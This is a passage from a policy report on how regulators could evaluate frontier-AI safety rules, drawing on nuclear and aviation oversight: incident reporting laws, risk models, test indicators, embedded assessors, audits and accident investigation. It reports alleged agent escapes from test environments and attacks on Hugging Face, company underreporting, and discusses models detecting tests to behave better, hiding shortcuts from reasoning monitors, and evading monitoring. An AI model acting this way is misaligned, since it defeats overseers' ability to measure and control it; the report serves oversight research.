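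For catastrophes, a larger denominator doesn't help. By the rule of three, if no accident has happened so far, the same amount of activity could still produce up to three on average. If eight developers go three years without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the expected number in the next three years of similar activity is three, or one a year. Counting billions of requests instead of 24 developer-years makes the rate per unit look tiny but leaves that bound unchanged.

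Requests to the same model aren't independent, because every copy has the same weaknesses. A billion harmless requests may therefore provide little evidence about the one that exploits a weakness.

An evaluator therefore can't use accident counts to judge whether rules prevent AI catastrophes. Counts of smaller harms, such as AI agents breaking into other organisations' computers, could become usable if regulators defined these incidents and required developers to report both the incidents and their agents' working hours.

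### Risk models for a system that changes

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A capability threshold describes something a model must not be able to do without further safeguards. A risk threshold limits the chance of harm, for example by stating how much a model may increase the likelihood of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage. They consider risk thresholds more principled, but a regulator can't check one without a risk model. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a discussion that included nuclear and aviation representatives, notes that these terms have no universally accepted definitions.

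A risk model needs a list of the ways harm could happen and a failure rate for each safeguard. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) recommend nuclear-style safety documentation for AI, but concede that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear than those of a nuclear one.

Developers could still model some of the paths to an accident that they know about. In an invented example, an agent tries to get out of its test environment in 1 run in 1,000. The environment fails to contain it 1 time in 100, and monitoring software misses 1 escape in 10. That makes one undetected escape per million runs, or ten a year for a developer that does 10 million runs a year.

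This calculation assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, but a model skilled enough to escape may also be better at evading the monitor. If the monitor misses half the escapes, the developer should expect 50 undetected ones a year. The rate of attempts is also uncertain. Engineers have decades of records on how often diesel generators fail to start, but an agent's behaviour depends on its training and task, and can change with each new model.

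Developers can already use risk models to find the weakest safeguard on a known path. They can stage escapes to measure how often a monitor misses one, and use the results in a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting.

Before comparing modelled risk across developers, a regulator would need to give them all the same list of paths to catastrophe. It would also need to have them test how often safeguards fail together, with their newest models trying to escape. Even then, the comparison would cover only the listed paths. An estimate of total risk isn't usable, because nobody can show that the list is nearly complete.

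### What developers must report

Precursor analysis needs compulsory reports of faults and a way to judge how dangerous each one was. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires reports from developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, they have 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

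| Incident | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output | Yes, death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real | Yes |
| A developer loses control of a model | Yes, death or injury |
| A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | No, but it must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe |

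SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and defines incidents in nearly the same way. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it did, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. The shorter deadline could help officials respond to an emergency, but it makes little difference to an evaluator, who needs several years of reports and cares much more about which events they cover.

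An attack in July 2026 shows how much these definitions leave out. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models (Headwaters Wire, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*). The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). By contrast, American nuclear companies must report any failure of a safety function, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

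Researchers will also have trouble getting the reports that developers do file. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law. From January 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year, and New York will start doing the same in January 2028. A total for the whole industry can't show which developer is improving. The NRC names the plant involved in every precursor. Anonymity can encourage people to report their own mistakes, but that is a weaker reason for it when the law compels companies to report.

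The second requirement, a way to judge how dangerous each event was, is harder to meet. The NRC has a risk model of each plant, so it can estimate how likely an event was to end in core damage. An analyst has no sound basis for estimating how likely the Hugging Face attack was to end in a catastrophe. A cruder measure could be enough to begin with, such as the number of safeguards still working when someone stopped the agents.

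Precursor analysis isn't usable under the present definitions. It would be if states required reports of every escape from a test environment and every unauthorised intrusion, harmful or not, and gave independent analysts access to the individual reports. New York's new oversight office can already add some reporting requirements by regulation. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policies and urge California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

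Developers also exchange some information privately. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement to share threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). This may help them fix problems, but it doesn't give outsiders data for counting incidents.

### How small a change the reports could reveal

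Suppose a state adopts a broad definition of an incident, later tightens its safety rules, and compares the two years before the change with the two years after. The coin-toss formula used to compare nuclear regimes gives the smallest change that the state would have an 80% chance of detecting:

| Developers | Reports per developer per year | Reports expected in the first two years | Smallest detectable fall | Smallest detectable rise |
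|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 86% | 164% |
| 8 | 3 | 48 | 49% | 65% |
| 10 | 10 | 200 | 26% | 30% |

For the fall in the middle row, the number of reports needed is

N = [(1.96 × ½ + 0.84 × √(0.662 × 0.338)) ÷ (0.662 − ½)]² ≈ 72,

or about 48 before the change and 24 after it. A rule that prevented a third of incidents would be a great success, and at eight developers with three reports each, the state would probably miss it.

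Ten reports per developer per year is plausible under a broad definition. California alleges that OpenAI's experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). Headwaters Wire reports that the complaint attributes this count to OpenAI. An evaluator would need to know how many test runs the count covers, and over what period, to turn it into a rate.

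Under the present narrow definitions, the whole industry might more realistically file one report a year. Even if new rules then stopped such incidents completely, the state would need about eight years of reports before the change and eight years with none after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

The table also assumes that incidents happen independently. The complaint against OpenAI describes a message board used by around 1,200 agents, so an evaluator could count what they did as one incident or as hundreds. If reports typically come in groups of four with a shared cause, 48 reports contain only 12 independent events, and the smallest detectable fall rises from 49% to about 80%.

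Changes in reporting could affect incident counts more than changes in safety do. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) reports that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI disclosed 28 of at least 80 incidents, or at most 35%. The suit also accuses the company of obstructing state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If all developers reported 35% of their incidents and the threat of lawsuits raised that to 70%, reports would double even if the number of incidents stayed the same. To allow for this, regulators would have to compare the reports with records that developers don't select, such as automatic logs of agents' network connections.

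### Test results as safety indicators

Developers can learn how a model behaves before any incident occurs by running it through thousands of tests. The results resemble the performance indicators that nuclear companies report and are much more plentiful than incident reports. But they can mislead if the model detects that it is being tested, or if training changes what its outputs reveal.

Suppose a developer tests two models in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and deliberately leaves gaps that a model could exploit. If the older model uses passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 40% of scenarios and its successor does so in 4%, a difference that large would almost never arise by chance, even with only 50 scenarios per model.

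However, the newer model may just be better at recognising tests. In the worst case, it would never break the rules when it recognised a test, and would otherwise break them as often as the older model. It would then score 4% if it recognised the test in 90% of scenarios, because it would break the rules in 40% of the remaining 10%.

Behrens and Özcan warn that advanced models can deceive people during tests, so evaluators can't dismiss this possibility. But a model might also suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour, in which case much of the measured improvement would be real.

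The developer could check the worst case by looking separately at scenarios in which the newer model's output showed no suspicion of being tested. If there were 40 of these, about 16 violations would be expected in the worst case. Finding none would put the upper bound on the violation rate at about 7.5%, far below the 40% expected in the worst case. This check would miss any recognition of the test that didn't appear in the output, and these scenarios might also have been less likely to elicit violations.

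Training can also hide a problem from an indicator. Some models write out their reasoning as they work, so an evaluator could count the tasks in which a model mentions taking an improper shortcut. Suppose a model takes a shortcut and mentions it in 30% of tasks, and takes one without mentioning it in another 10%. The developer then penalises any mention of shortcuts during training. If mentioned shortcuts fell to 10% of tasks and unmentioned ones rose to 25%, the indicator would fall by two-thirds, but the share of tasks in which the model takes a shortcut would fall only from 40% to 35%.

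Reactor equipment, such as a diesel generator, works the same whether or not anyone records its performance. Reactor operators, however, can keep a reactor running to avoid recording a shutdown. With AI, both the developer and the model can respond to measurement. The developer can train a model to do well on a test, and the model can also behave differently in tests than in real use.

AI test results can already serve as warnings. A 40% violation rate would be good evidence of a problem, since a model has no obvious reason to behave worse in a test than in real use. A low rate is weaker evidence of safety. Regulators could strengthen that evidence by requiring some tests that developers never see or use in training, and checking the results against records of real use. They should also ignore small differences, because reliably telling a violation rate of 4% from one of 4.2% would take about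 150,000 scenarios for each model.

### Models that last only months

AI models also change too quickly for evaluators to copy aviation's use of service experience. According to Downer, the FAA can predict an airliner's reliability because each new design differs little from earlier ones with long records. An AI developer may replace a model within months, and the new one can behave very differently. In the invented sandbox example, the successor broke the limits a tenth as often, so the old model's record would have been a poor guide to the new one. The next model could break them more often.

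A popular model may handle more requests in a few months than Concorde made flights in 27 years, but the conditions of use keep changing even while the model stays the same, because users find new tasks for it and developers connect it to new tools. Service experience can be used to estimate how often a model makes common mistakes in familiar tasks, but not to predict rare disasters with its successor, unless developers start changing their models in small steps and can show that the changes don't affect dangerous behaviour.

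### Comparing developers, or runs within one developer

Evaluators can't use difference-in-differences to judge the current state laws on frontier AI, because the method needs companies that a new rule doesn't affect. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed. All three laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Largely the same few developers fall under all of them, so an evaluator can't treat the states as separate groups. Smaller companies escape some of the duties, but they don't train comparable models.

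AI developers can, however, run experiments that would be impossible at a nuclear plant, because their agents repeat similar tasks so often. If a regulator were considering a rule that requires closer monitoring of agents, a developer could test it on a randomly chosen half of its agents' runs. If agents broke their limits in 1 run in 10,000 under ordinary monitoring, and closer monitoring halved that rate, the trial would need about 450,000 runs in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a twofold difference between two nuclear regimes would take 230,000 reactor-years under each.

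Closer monitoring would also catch more violations, which could make the stricter half look worse. To avoid this, reviewers who don't know which half a run belongs to should examine random samples from both with equal care. The developer would also have to stop agents in one half from exchanging information with agents in the other.

Such trials could be used now to test whether one safeguard reduces minor violations at one developer, and a regulator could repeat them at other developers before making the safeguard compulsory. The regulator would still have to assume that fewer minor violations mean fewer catastrophes. The NRC makes a similar assumption when it counts unplanned shutdowns.

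## Audits, resident inspectors and inquiries applied to frontier AI

Incident counts and tests of safeguards depend on records the developers keep. Nuclear and aviation evaluators had the same problem, and often dealt with it by sending people to inspect in person. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors work inside their companies, on terms the companies largely control.

### Would AI developers police one another?

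American nuclear companies have evaluated one another through INPO since 1979. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) drew eight lessons for AI developers from such schemes, four from aviation and four from nuclear power. They used regulatory documents, expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories. They made two recommendations for national regulators and five for industry bodies, including the Frontier Model Forum, which AI developers set up. They argue that voluntary schemes can apply the companies' own expertise and resources to new risks.

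By their account, industry bodies had been key to improving safety in both industries. Studying successes is a reasonable way to learn how such bodies work, but it can't show how often they fail.

In Rees's account, INPO relied on a shared fear of accidents, leaders with similar training and the NRC's power to shut down a plant. For INPO's first two decades, its members were also mostly utilities with local monopolies, so one company could teach another how to maintain its pumps without losing customers.

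AI developers only partly share the fear of a common disaster. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed some of their training after a series of incidents that included the Hugging Face attack. A bad enough accident at one developer could bring strict rules for all of them, but a smaller one might only send that developer's customers to a rival. A developer that shares its methods may also help a rival overtake it.

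An INPO for AI could therefore help developers exchange warnings about attacks and failed safeguards, which reveal little about how to build a better model. It is poorly suited to inspecting developers, because the inspectors would come from competitors and no regulator backs them as the NRC backs INPO.

### The assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge, in which the evaluators' role includes verifying safety practices, reporting incidents and examining how the company trains its models. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise the same month.

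Outsiders had previously mostly tested finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that risk depends on a company's procedures as well, such as whether its monitoring covers every model its staff use. Testing the model alone would not reveal a gap in that monitoring.

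Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out Apollo's plans, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes its publication terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of the agreements.

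| Arrangement | Length | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Began October 2026 | Employee-like, including internal tools | Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months, six staff | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
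| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected safety tests and many past transcripts | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information; no results on models used only inside the company |

METR will also examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that the company's own tests missed. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to technical help than to an audit.

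The ban on results about internal models is a serious limit, because outsiders can't examine those models themselves. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. That list could help an evaluator notice when a company starts refusing more requests, which may mean that it has something to hide or just that assessors are asking for more.

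Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx made the same complaint about OpenAI's whole programme, pointing out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz thought the pilots were well worth having but fell short of what Altman had promised.

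### Comparison with resident inspectors

The NRC's resident inspectors can hear a pump making an odd noise or see oil under a generator. Being in the building matters less at an AI company, where most of the evidence is in training records, logs and messages. A remote inspector who can read these at any time may learn more than an on-site inspector who has to ask for each file. Inspectors would still need to visit for some work, such as examining a model's weights without creating another copy that someone could steal.

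Continuous access matters because the danger can change between visits. A developer's staff may use a new model for months before the company releases it, or use one that is never released. An assessor who visits for six weeks sees only the models in use at that time. By this standard, METR's arrangement at Anthropic is the closest to resident inspection, and the OpenAI pilots are more like the IAEA's visits to regulators.

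METR's first large assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At 40 hours a week, that is about 1,100 hours, close to what the NRC will now spend in a year on baseline inspection at a typical two-reactor site. But METR spent those hours mainly on the pace of Anthropic's research.

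The biggest difference from the NRC is that nuclear companies can't legally send its inspectors away. Gyges objects that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff. He also cites METR's disclosure that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, which removes one conflict of interest but not the others. An assessor who hopes to be invited back may write a milder report than one with a legal right to inspect.

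Resident inspection could work well for AI if the law gave inspectors access and let them talk to any employee. Under voluntary agreements, evaluators should treat a critical report as strong evidence and a reassuring one as weaker, especially when the company chose what the assessors could see.

### Two assessments of Anthropic's research

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report illustrates what an outside reader can add. The public version acknowledged that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

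In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR, which could read both versions of the report, calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

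METR then made its own estimate, using data up to late October. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

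The disagreement over the August report was mostly about how to describe the same figures. Outsiders could not have found it by reading the public version, which is a good argument for giving assessors the private one. The review is a weaker check on the figures themselves, because METR relied on Anthropic's data and about fifteen interviews with its staff, and did not ask to try the unreleased models. An error in the data could have misled both METR and Anthropic.

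It also shows the problem with a sharp threshold when the measurement is this uncertain. A company whose estimate could reasonably be 1.7 or 2.3 can choose the method that keeps the estimate below 2. A rule could avoid this by applying as soon as the plausible range includes the threshold, though it would sometimes apply too early.

Most readers have to take METR's conclusions on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's team found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the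 same day that commercial secrecy was no reason not to share the report with Parliament in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

Byrne's compromise is sensible. NRC inspectors also see trade secrets, and a parliamentary committee or a second team of assessors could check METR's reasoning without publishing anything that would help a competitor.

### What an auditor could check

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, are voluntary.

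Cotra worries that it is too early to talk of auditing AI companies. Financial auditors check standardised accounts against settled rules, but AI companies don't make standardised claims about safety, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra wants developers to publish more of the underlying evidence so that researchers can work out better standards.

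This objection is strong against an audit that certifies a model as safe, but weaker against an audit of the developer's conduct, which can be done without a theory of how dangerous the models are. If a developer's safety framework promises to test every new model before staff use it, an auditor can pick ten models and compare the dates of testing and first use. The auditor could also choose twenty warnings from employees or monitoring software and find out what the company did about each one.

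ICAO's audits suggest that AI developers will improve their documents faster than their practices, so auditors should spend most of their time examining decisions rather than manuals. Audits done this way can test whether AI companies follow the rules, but they can't yet show whether following the rules makes a catastrophe less likely.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR put Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI through the same exercise over one month and had access to each company's most capable internal models. Repeating such an exercise every year would show changes at each company, and the results would be much easier to interpret than those of separate audits by four firms with different methods.

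### Evaluation designs for a handful of developers

An AI regulator could learn more about its rules by planning the evaluation before the rules take effect. With only about five developers to study, some evaluation designs are much better than others.

The regulator could have two teams assess the same developer separately and compare their results. Suppose two teams score each of five developers out of 100, and their scores differ by 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 points. The typical error in one team's score is then

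√[(4² + 6² + 8² + 10² + 12²) ÷ (2 × 5)] = 6 points.

If one team scored each developer before a new rule and another team did so afterwards, the average score would have to change by about 11 points for the regulator to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Using two teams each time would reduce that to about 7.5 points. The regulator needs enough qualified assessors, and they are scarce. METR, for example, already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Two teams can also agree and both be wrong if they rely on the same company data.

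A developer and an outside body could instead take turns doing the same check, as Boeing and the FAA did with new aircraft. This suits frequent checks, such as deciding whether an alert from monitoring software was serious. As with the aircraft, assigning turns at random and blindly rechecking a sample would make the results more reliable. The design is almost useless for approving major models because there are too few releases. Five developers with four releases a year each would produce 40 in two years, 20 for each kind of reviewer. If outside reviewers found a serious problem in half of their releases, the trial would have an 80% chance of exposing lax company reviewers only if the company reviewers found one in about a tenth of theirs. Alternation also compares only the reviewers and doesn't measure whether the check prevents harm.

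Another option is to introduce a rule at one developer at a time, in random order, and assess all of them at every stage. Five developers can be ordered in 120 ways. If the rule had no effect, the chance that the real order would match the pattern of improvements better than every other order is 1 in 120. Splitting the same five developers into two that start early and three that start late allows only ten groupings, so even a perfect result would arise by chance one time in ten. Introducing the rule at one developer at a time is therefore far more informative, though with four developers the chance of a perfect result rises to 1 in 24.

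A staggered start requires a legislature willing to treat competitors differently for a year or two, which the companies that go first would resent. The delay would also be hard to defend if the rule addressed an urgent danger. Imitation could also spoil the comparison, because a rule imposed on one developer might change how the others behave before it applies to them. Altman, for example, promised outside evaluators in response to Anthropic's pledge within the same month.

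Whichever design it chooses, the regulator should publish its questions, and the results that would count as failure, before the rule starts. The NRC didn't do this when it cut inspections. For AI, a question might be how many known gaps in containment remain open after 90 days, or how often an outside team can reproduce a developer's published safety result. The regulator would need at least one round of answers from before the rule, which for the Illinois audits means collecting them in 2027.

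Fixed questions go out of date quickly when models change every few months, and developers will prepare for any question they have seen. The regulator could keep half the questions the same every year, for comparison, and let assessors choose the rest. This is the cheapest of the designs and the easiest to start now, but it can't by itself separate the rule's effect from the effects of everything else that changed in the same year.

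### A standing accident investigator

The NTSB investigates air accidents in the United States and can criticise the FAA because it is independent of it. It can compel evidence but can't issue rules or fines. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman had proposed a similar National Algorithms Safety Board by 2017.

Private groups do some of this work for AI. METR has published a brief independent investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in the Hugging Face attack, and Transluce also investigates incidents. But a nonprofit can't compel a company to hand over records. California's attorney general can in the lawsuit over OpenAI's agents, but a lawsuit is meant to establish liability, and a company defending itself has reason to reveal as little as possible.

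A public investigator would need the power to demand logs, internal messages and the exact version of the model involved. Developers would have to keep these for a fixed period, as airliners keep flight data. Otherwise, a company might delete an experimental model before anyone realised what the model had done.

With those records, an investigator could rerun the accident, which the NTSB can't do. Suppose a copy of the model, restarted 1,000 times from the same point with the same instructions, breaks out in 30 of the runs. The risk was then 3% each time, too high to call the accident a freak event. Repeating the runs with one safeguard strengthened would show how much that safeguard helps. The reruns would need a sealed copy of the original environment, and a model that recognised the copy might behave better than it did the first time.

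Investigators would also need witnesses who can speak freely. OpenAI dismissed some of its safety staff in the autumn of 2026. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) concluded that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps whistleblowers at AI companies, saw the dismissals as evidence against self-policing. Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, other employees may now hesitate to talk to outsiders.

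The present agreements don't solve this. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo can't publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Apollo can, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. A law could let investigators interview any employee without a manager present and make it illegal to punish the employee for it. American law keeps the NTSB's conclusions about the cause of an accident out of lawsuits for damages, which makes companies more willing to cooperate. Victims might object to the same rule for AI, but they could still use the underlying records in court.

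Accident investigation is the easiest to transfer to frontier AI of all the methods that depend on access and judgement. It needs no agreed measure of exposure, no model of total risk and no comparison group, and investigators can learn from one well-documented incident which safeguard failed and whether the regulator knew. AI developers already have enough incidents to occupy a small investigative agency. The agency should also examine some randomly chosen agent runs where nothing went wrong, to guard against hindsight bias.
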